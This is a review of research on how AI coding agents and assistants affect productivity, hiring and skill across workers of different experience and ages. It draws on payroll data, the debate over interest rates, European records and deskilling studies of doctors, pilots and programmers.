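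Usage records from Cursor suggest that agents suit experienced people better than code completion did. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of these records by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Organisations merged 39% more code each week after Cursor made its agent the default, compared with organisations that did not have it. Workers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, even among people with similar roles and seniority. Less experienced workers had been more likely to accept suggestions from code completion.

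Experienced developers may accept more code because they make better requests. The trade publication LeadDev reports that they were more likely to ask the agent to plan the work or explain existing code, not just write new code. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of benefit because developers may have to fix code after accepting it, although in Sarkar's data the share of code that organisations later reversed did not change significantly.

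A trial with students gives more support to the idea that agents help beginners, at least at first. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students built software with either an agent or a chatbot. In the first task, those with agents were more productive and their previous skill had less visible effect on the result, which suggests that agents help weaker programmers catch up. But they understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend in a second task.

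More capable agents could again change who gains. In the invented example, cutting the expert's checking and repairs from 2.6 hours to 1.5 would turn a 20% loss of time into a saving of about 17%. Beginners could save even more if the output were usually right, because they take so long to do the work by hand, but they would still be less likely than experts to notice when it was wrong.

### Experience is not age

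What counts as experience varies greatly between studies, and in some of them an experienced worker could easily be under 30.

| Study | AI tested | Measure of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | GPT-3 assistant, 2020–21 | Months in the job, with more than a year as the top group |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Tools in use up to the end of 2024 | Years of activity on GitHub |
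| METR | Tools of early 2025, then of late 2025 and early 2026 | Experienced developers only, with a median of 10 years in the later trial |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code completion and agents, 2022–26 | Recent coding activity |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent, 2025 | Years of work experience |

Industry estimates suggest that 60% of customer support agents leave each year, so a 23-year-old can be an experienced agent. The study's results for newcomers therefore imply that young people will gain only if most newcomers are young. The study doesn't show whether they were, because it recorded agents' tenure, location, manager and employer but not their age.

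Samples of skilled developers can be young too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten "experienced" developers who worked with GitHub Copilot and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. Their average age was 32, with a standard deviation of 3.3 years, which in a group of ten means that none could have been older than 41.

Experience is also hard to separate from birth cohort, because coding assistants arrived so recently. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed 48 developers between June and September 2026 about how they found programming with and without AI. Those with at least five years' experience rated work without AI 0.28 points higher than less experienced developers did, and work with AI about 0.26 points lower. This may be an effect of career stage, if they have become attached to a craft they know well. It may instead be a cohort effect, if they prefer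 the way they first learned to program, before these tools were common.

These are ratings of how the work felt. They can't substitute for measurements of output, because participants in METR's first trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) grouped 15 professional developers by when they entered the occupation: before 2022, in 2022 or 2023, and from 2024 onwards. This is closer to a comparison of cohorts, but it has the same difficulty, because nobody in the most recent cohort could have had much more than two years' professional experience when interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026. Comparing people at the same career stage would require waiting until the later entrants had worked as long as the earlier ones have now, and by then the tools would be different.

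Adding dates of birth to existing trials would often not be enough to show how gains differ by age. If one in ten of the developers in Cui and colleagues' experiments were over 50, and their output varied as much as everyone else's, the standard error of their estimated gain would be about 33 percentage points, compared with 10 for the whole sample. An estimated gain of 50% for that group would then not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

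Without results by age, it is unclear whether a 55-year-old newcomer gains as much from AI as a 25-year-old one. The older newcomer might take longer to learn the tool, or might judge its output better because of experience in another occupation. It is also unclear whether senior developers on GitHub gained because of what they knew or because they differed from newcomers in some other way. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether older workers in other occupations would gain too.

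A large call centre could answer part of this question from its own records. It hires constantly, often has newcomers of very different ages doing the same work, and knows their dates of birth. If it gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teams, it could compare 25-year-old and 55-year-old recruits who started in the same month. A trial that asks people to give up AI they already use would be less informative. If older workers were less attached to the tools, more of them would agree to take part, while the younger workers who gain most would decline.

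## Employment records: young entrants and workers over 55

AI makes many beginners more productive, which could lead employers to hire more of them or to manage with fewer. American payroll records show that since late 2022, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the rest. Economists disagree about how much of the difference AI caused. The evidence on people over 55 is more limited and points to job losses rather than early retirement.

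### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms. The August 2026 version of their study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and counted the workers of each age in each group.

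OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. If these occupations had grown like the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall is:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

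Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, and total employment in that age group fell by only about 2%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

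The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay changed little by comparison, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

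The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to measure how much AI use in each occupation automates work and how much complements it. The table shows the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use, holding the other kind and overall use constant.

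| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% (not significant) |
| 31–34 | −1.7% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |
| 35–40 | −1.4% (not significant) | +0.4% (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% (not significant) | +1.5% (significant only at the 10% level) |

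This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously spare the occupations where AI complements workers. But the measure reflects how Claude's users work, which may differ from how employers use AI. Meng and Chen made a similar comparison with government survey data in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Their result was in the same direction but too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

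In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the main cause was the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and then fell steeply.

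They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies until that August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

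A hiring slowdown can shrink the youngest age group most even if employers are not targeting young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it stops hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. For this to explain the payroll results, hiring must have slowed more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, and the job postings suggest it did.

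In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate. But this control is weak because it is based on the effects of interest rates before 2020, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and ignores workers' ages. It could easily miss a slump in hiring at software companies in 2022.

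They concede part of the argument about timing. When they control for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline among exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so they accept that earlier losses probably had other causes, at least in part. A later start makes AI a more plausible cause, since firms could by then buy AI tools designed for business. But it also means the 19% shortfall, which is measured from November 2022, probably includes losses that AI did not cause.

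The gap has continued to widen since interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the interest-rate explanation, but a single lasting cut in hiring would produce the same pattern. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and so has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 in late 2022, the group shrinks by 20 a year until it levels off at 320 in late 2026. The widening therefore shows that hiring stayed low, but employers may not have made further cuts. Anyone who blames interest rates still has to explain why hiring did not recover when rates fell.

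Job postings could help settle the matter. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel up to August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing juniors in particular. But *The Capability Transfer* cites more recent figures from the job site Indeed, which show that entry-level postings in May 2026 were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. Those figures cover the whole US job market, so they don't show whether the gap was wider in exposed occupations.

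### Earlier trends and education

Even before ChatGPT, employment in exposed occupations had diverged from employment in less exposed ones. It held up better during the pandemic, probably because office staff could work from home. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had occurred by November 2022 and could be a return to normal. The other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs well below their pre-pandemic position, which a simple return to normal can't explain but a longer-term decline in demand for young office workers could.

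Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation because exposed occupations employ far more graduates. Anything else that harmed recent graduates would look like an effect of AI. The table shows how the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for other features of those occupations.

| Control | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
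|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9% | −19.3% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% | −17.4% |
| Working from home | −15.2% | −18.5% |
| Share of graduates | −9.1% (significant only at the 10% level) | −5.9% (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0% (not significant) | −5.1% (not significant) |

Controlling for education cuts the gap by at least half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the control may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are strongest in the kind of knowledge universities teach. If so, the estimate without the control is better. The smaller estimate is better if the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, or if demand for graduates fell for some reason other than AI.

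Grouping occupations by their share of workers with degrees doesn't resolve this. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so a problem specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell almost regardless of exposure. This counts against the AI explanation, although these occupations are too similar in exposure for a strong test.

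Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that it accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link remained.

### What national data show

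The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, so it may not reflect the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young workers grew about 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024 (95% confidence interval for the difference: −5.5 to +1.1 points). The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13 points.

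The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where ADP shows a gap of 7 points but the national survey shows the most exposed jobs growing about 25 points more than the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll study overstates how many openings have disappeared.

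Meng and Chen repeated the Stanford calculation with more recent figures from the Current Population Survey and found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations lagged by about 13% (confidence interval roughly 4% to 23%). In their main comparison, which also subtracts changes among workers aged 30 to 49, the gap was about 2% up to June 2025 and 12% after that.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed in this survey, and the gap arose because employment in other groups grew. The gap also shrank from 12% to 2%, and was no longer statistically significant, when Meng and Chen gave every occupation in every state equal weight regardless of size. The national data therefore support the direction of the payroll finding but not its exact size.

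Any effect on total unemployment is small so far. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that AI exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers.

### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Young people often do worse in a downturn, and the jobs exposed to AI may be ones where this happens. To test this, Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official figures on employment by industry, age and state, for the 21 states with data throughout the 2001 episode. The table gives changes in employment as percentages, converted from logarithms.

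| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Late 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% (not significant) |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

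The last row compares young with older workers after adjusting for changes in other industries. In the recent period, young workers' employment fell to 0.87 of its starting level in exposed industries and rose to 1.09 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.80. The same ratio for older workers is 0.95. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives about 0.84, a decline of about 16% for young workers relative to older workers.

Generative AI could not have caused either earlier decline, so a relative decline of this size is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause. Employers hired fewer young people in the same industries 25 years ago, probably because the dot-com boom ended and a recession followed.

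In the earlier episodes, however, employment in exposed industries fell among older workers too, whereas recently it held steady or rose slightly. The recent decline among younger workers also came without a general recession, and it was larger than in almost all of the periods without a downturn that Meng and Chen examined between 2004 and 2019. But whatever caused it may have affected whole sectors rather than the industries most exposed to AI. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, gaps at least as large as the observed one appeared about 12% of the time.

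### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should give better evidence than comparing occupations. *Is AI Leaving Young Workers Behind?* (Nurski, 2025) summarises a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for "AI integrators", people who build AI into its operations. From 2023, adopters hired junior staff more slowly than the other firms did.

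However, firms that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways. They may have been planning to reorganise or cut costs anyway. If they were already growing before adoption, that can bias the comparison in AI's favour, which may explain why another study found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

Raymond and Dillon (2026) reduced this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub when it launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. These firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot during a review was easier than buying it separately, because the lawyers and security staff were already discussing the contract. Some firms therefore adopted it earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

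A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They also hired fewer technical workers, about 51 a quarter instead of 55. Only some of the reviewed firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, to about 39 people a quarter.

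Firms that adopted AI because of their review hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced ones did not change. They did not dismiss more people, but they became choosier about experienced recruits, who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals did not fall, so a general hiring freeze at contract time is an unlikely explanation.

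This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced entry-level hiring. It comes from an occupation where AI clearly makes some beginners faster, so being more productive evidently does not guarantee beginners jobs. The same data also support the sceptics, since Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to the wider economy.

The results cover large firms and one coding assistant up to mid-2025. Young engineers whom these firms did not hire may have found work at smaller companies or in other technical jobs. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring does not make the product look good.

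Managers elsewhere may be slower to make the same choice. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers rated their willingness to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Their willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when the tasks were more complex. These ratings are weak evidence of what managers would do under pressure to cut costs, but they suggest that the effect depends on the kind of work juniors do.

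Employers can also keep junior jobs and change what they involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to identify the tasks in more than nine million American job advertisements. From late 2023, the average advertised job became less exposed to AI. About half of the decline came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, and almost two-fifths from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. At junior level, both the mix and the tasks changed, while at senior level it was mainly the mix. Studies that use fixed exposure scores miss the changes in tasks.

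### Evidence from Europe

Danish data show no effect of AI adoption on young people's jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to detailed records of employment and pay. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, the effects on earnings and hours were precisely estimated at zero, and workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor destroyed more jobs than others. Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, but it fell no more where employers had adopted AI.

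This is strong evidence against a large early effect in Denmark, because the study measured adoption directly. Comparing only exposed and unexposed occupations would have shown the decline and could have suggested that AI caused it. The result is compatible with the Copilot study, since Danish employers may have used AI differently, and an effect limited to junior programmers could disappear in an average across 11 occupations.

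Swedish records look more like the American ones. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) compared workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same employers, using records of the entire employed population. By early 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations, relative to the others, had fallen by 5.5% for 22- to 25-year-olds and risen by 1.3% for workers over 50.

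Sweden also offers a test of the interest-rate argument, because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise and by a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but only the first drop was statistically significant. When exposure is measured with the scores common in American studies, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that higher interest rates reduced the number of vacancies, while AI changed who filled them.

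They advise caution about the second half of that conclusion. The groups were already on different trends before ChatGPT, although among young workers those trends ran opposite to the later decline. Swedish employment law also protects long-serving staff, which gives firms another reason to let adjustment fall on newcomers. Kauhanen and Rouvinen made the same kind of within-employer comparison in Finland and found no effect on young workers.

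French evidence is also mixed. A 2026 study of permanent contracts by Palladino and colleagues, cited by Meng and Chen, found that young workers in highly exposed jobs were less likely to be recruited and less likely to have their contracts ended. This resembles the American combination of low hiring and few departures. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms grew and employed more people after adopting AI between 2017 and 2020. The result shows that AI can increase employment, but because those systems predate ChatGPT, it doesn't show that chatbots or agents do.

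### Will the gap follow young workers as they age?

The decline among 22- to 25-year-olds could be limited to the start of their careers, or it could persist as this cohort ages. Those who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were mostly 26 to 29 by mid-2026, so a cohort effect should begin to appear in the next age group up.

There are some signs of a decline among workers in their late twenties. In the Current Population Survey, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of about 8% among 26- to 29-year-olds in exposed occupations between mid-2025 and late 2026, and none among those aged 30 to 34. In Sweden, the decline for ages 26 to 30 was 4.9%, almost as large as for the youngest group. In the ADP data, the gap at ages 26 to 30 was about 5% to 7%, depending on the sample, and only the larger figure was statistically significant.

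The same figures would appear if AI had begun to take over the work of people with a few years' experience. Researchers would need to follow individuals to tell the two explanations apart. If 28-year-olds who found AI-exposed jobs in 2022 are doing as well as earlier cohorts did, while those who didn't find one are still behind, the problem is getting into those jobs.

Older applicants may also be taking some of the remaining entry-level jobs. *The Capability Transfer* cites Indeed figures showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level positions in May 2026, more than any other group. If an employer fills a junior post with a 38-year-old instead of a 23-year-old, payroll data would show one fewer young worker in a job, even though the employer had not reduced hiring.

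### Workers over 55

In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) examined whether older Americans in jobs exposed to AI have become more likely to stop working. The study used the Current Population Survey to check whether employed workers aged 55 and over were still employed a year later.

The data run from 2014 to early 2026. They leave out the worst of the pandemic and anyone whose year between interviews included ChatGPT's release. Each occupation has an AI exposure score from 0 to 100. The scores in this sample average 54, with a standard deviation of 18.

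Before ChatGPT, older people in exposed jobs were less likely to stop working than others, even after Sanzenbacher adjusted for education, pay and other characteristics. A score 18 points higher was associated with an exit rate about 0.55 percentage points lower. That advantage has almost disappeared:

| Status a year later | Change after ChatGPT for each 18 points of exposure | Statistically significant |
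|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | +0.50 points | Yes |
| Unemployed and looking for work | +0.28 points | Yes |
| Not looking for work | +0.28 points | No |
| Retired, by their own account | Close to zero | No |

The model implies that the yearly chance of stopping work rose from 8.7% to 11.1% for older computer programmers and from 13.5% to 13.7% for older painters. The programmers are still less likely to stop working than the painters.

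Unemployment clearly rose among older workers. During computerization, by contrast, most older workers who left their jobs did not look for another. The estimated rise in people who stopped looking for work is just as large but less precise, so the data can't rule out that AI is also pushing older people out of the labour force.

Sanzenbacher did not compare these workers with younger ones in the same occupations. If programmers of every age were more likely to lose their jobs after 2022, because of interest rates or the end of the pandemic technology boom, the method would count the losses among older programmers as part of the change linked to AI. Sanzenbacher notes another possible cause: government cuts to research funding may have hit exposed jobs especially hard. A comparison with people in their forties, like the one economists used to study computers, would remove the effect of shocks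 that hit both groups equally.

### Why the payroll study shows no gap for older workers

These results differ from those of the payroll study, in which experienced workers showed no comparable gap, but the two studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count how many people over 50 have jobs in each occupation. Sanzenbacher follows people over 55 who already had a job and records whether they still have one. If a firm dismisses a 60-year-old accountant and hires a 52-year-old, the number of accountants over 50 stays the same, but the 60-year-old is out of work.

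The payroll study also found that workers were leaving their employers less often. Some of those who leave resign to take a better job. In a weak job market, fewer people resign, which can hide a rise in the number who leave and become unemployed.

The samples also differ. The main payroll figures cover full-time staff at firms that stayed in business and in the ADP sample throughout, so they miss people who lost their jobs when an employer closed. The national survey includes part-time workers and people at small firms. The payroll study's oldest group includes people aged 50 to 54, who may be doing better than those over 60.

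Even without these differences, the two estimates would be compatible. Suppose the most and least exposed fifths of occupations differ by 50 points on Sanzenbacher's scale. The estimate then implies about 1.4 percentage points more exits a year in the most exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, that would add up to 5% of the workforce if employers replaced nobody and nobody returned. The payroll estimate for people over 50 is a gap of about 1%, with a confidence interval of roughly −7% to +5%. That interval excludes a decline as large as the one among the youngest workers but includes the smaller one that Sanzenbacher's figures imply.

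*The Capability Transfer* cites OECD data in which people aged 55 to 64 accounted for two-thirds of employment gains between early 2024 and early 2026. These gains among older people in general don't show how AI has affected their employment, because aging populations and later retirement would raise that share even if AI had no effect.

### Are people retiring to avoid AI?

Newspapers have reported on workers who chose to retire rather than learn to use AI. Sanzenbacher treats these stories as anecdotes. If many people were retiring for this reason, retirement should have risen more after 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, but the change estimated from survey data so far is close to zero.

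Some retirements caused by AI could still be missing from the data. A 61-year-old who loses a job may spend months looking for another before giving up, and would count as unemployed if the second survey interview came during the search. Earlier research that Sanzenbacher cites found that losing a job often leads to early retirement. Someone who retires this way is not avoiding AI, even if they give the same survey answer as a former colleague who left voluntarily.

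Exposure scores also don't show who faced pressure to use AI. A better test would be to ask people in their late fifties when they plan to retire, then compare how often they leave earlier than planned at employers that introduce AI and at those that don't.

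## Studies of skill: forgetting and never learning

When workers use AI, experienced ones may lose skills (deskilling) and beginners may never acquire them (missed skill formation). The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of doctors with nearly 28 years' experience on average, but two similar studies found no such effect. Randomized experiments give firmer evidence that people learn less when they hand a new task to AI.

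### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. They examined whether doctors became worse at finding adenomas when the AI was off.

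The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

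All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their average of 27.6 years' experience suggests an average age of a little over 50.

Other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have caused the decline. The new patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. Detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck.

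Detection was also puzzlingly low with AI switched on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than before the clinics had it. Yet in 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

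If AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. They did almost as many unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived as before, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Regular days without AI might not prevent such a lapse, since the Polish doctors already had such days.

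### Results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, later | When the later measurement took place |
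|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment. With AI switched on, the less experienced doctors' rate had risen to 39.5%, while the experienced doctors' rate had barely moved. The less experienced doctors averaged 41 years old and the experienced doctors 51, so this compares career stages rather than young and old workers.

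Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A Japanese study by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, counts against this explanation. They studied a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in detection in the other rooms. But three years of additional experience could have hidden a small loss.

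The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Deskilling is therefore a risk worth studying further, but not yet an established effect.

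### Airline pilots

Aviation has a longer record, because airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots could still mostly read the instruments and control the aircraft, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite, pilots who had not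 flown for four months similarly kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their command of procedures. Most office work that AI takes over is more like navigating than steering, so workers may also need to practise it often.

The simulator study has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Hand-eye skills may also be less durable than that study suggests. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach without automation. Practice was a better predictor of their precision than total experience or time since flight school. Both of the latter rise with age, so a lack of practice seems to matter more than being an older pilot.

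Workers may not notice that they have lost a skill. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled. They flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. If office workers judge their own skills no more accurately, surveys about whether AI has weakened those skills will miss some of the loss.

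Workers may not practise a skill even when they are allowed to. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor them. An analyst whose employer tracks output has a similar reason not to write a report without AI.

### Learning an unfamiliar tool with AI

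In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when people use AI for work they have not yet learned to do. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

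Programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test than those who had not. The gap is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest for questions about finding and explaining errors. People without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to do so. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, although four of the 26 people without it failed to finish.

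These programmers were beginners only with this library. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and most were aged 25 to 35. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. A 55-year-old accountant who lets AI handle an unfamiliar system could therefore also fail to learn it. The risk is greater for people starting their careers because they have more left to learn.

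The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. Someone who goes on to use Trio every day might soon catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, since people have to think about the task to ask a chatbot good questions.

Other studies have found no harm. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which novice programmers completed more tasks with an AI code generator and did no worse later without it. Customer-support agents also kept much of their extra speed when their AI assistant stopped working.

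### Which ways of using AI protect learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
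| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. People who asked only about concepts were almost as fast as those who had AI write everything, so learning didn't have to take much longer.

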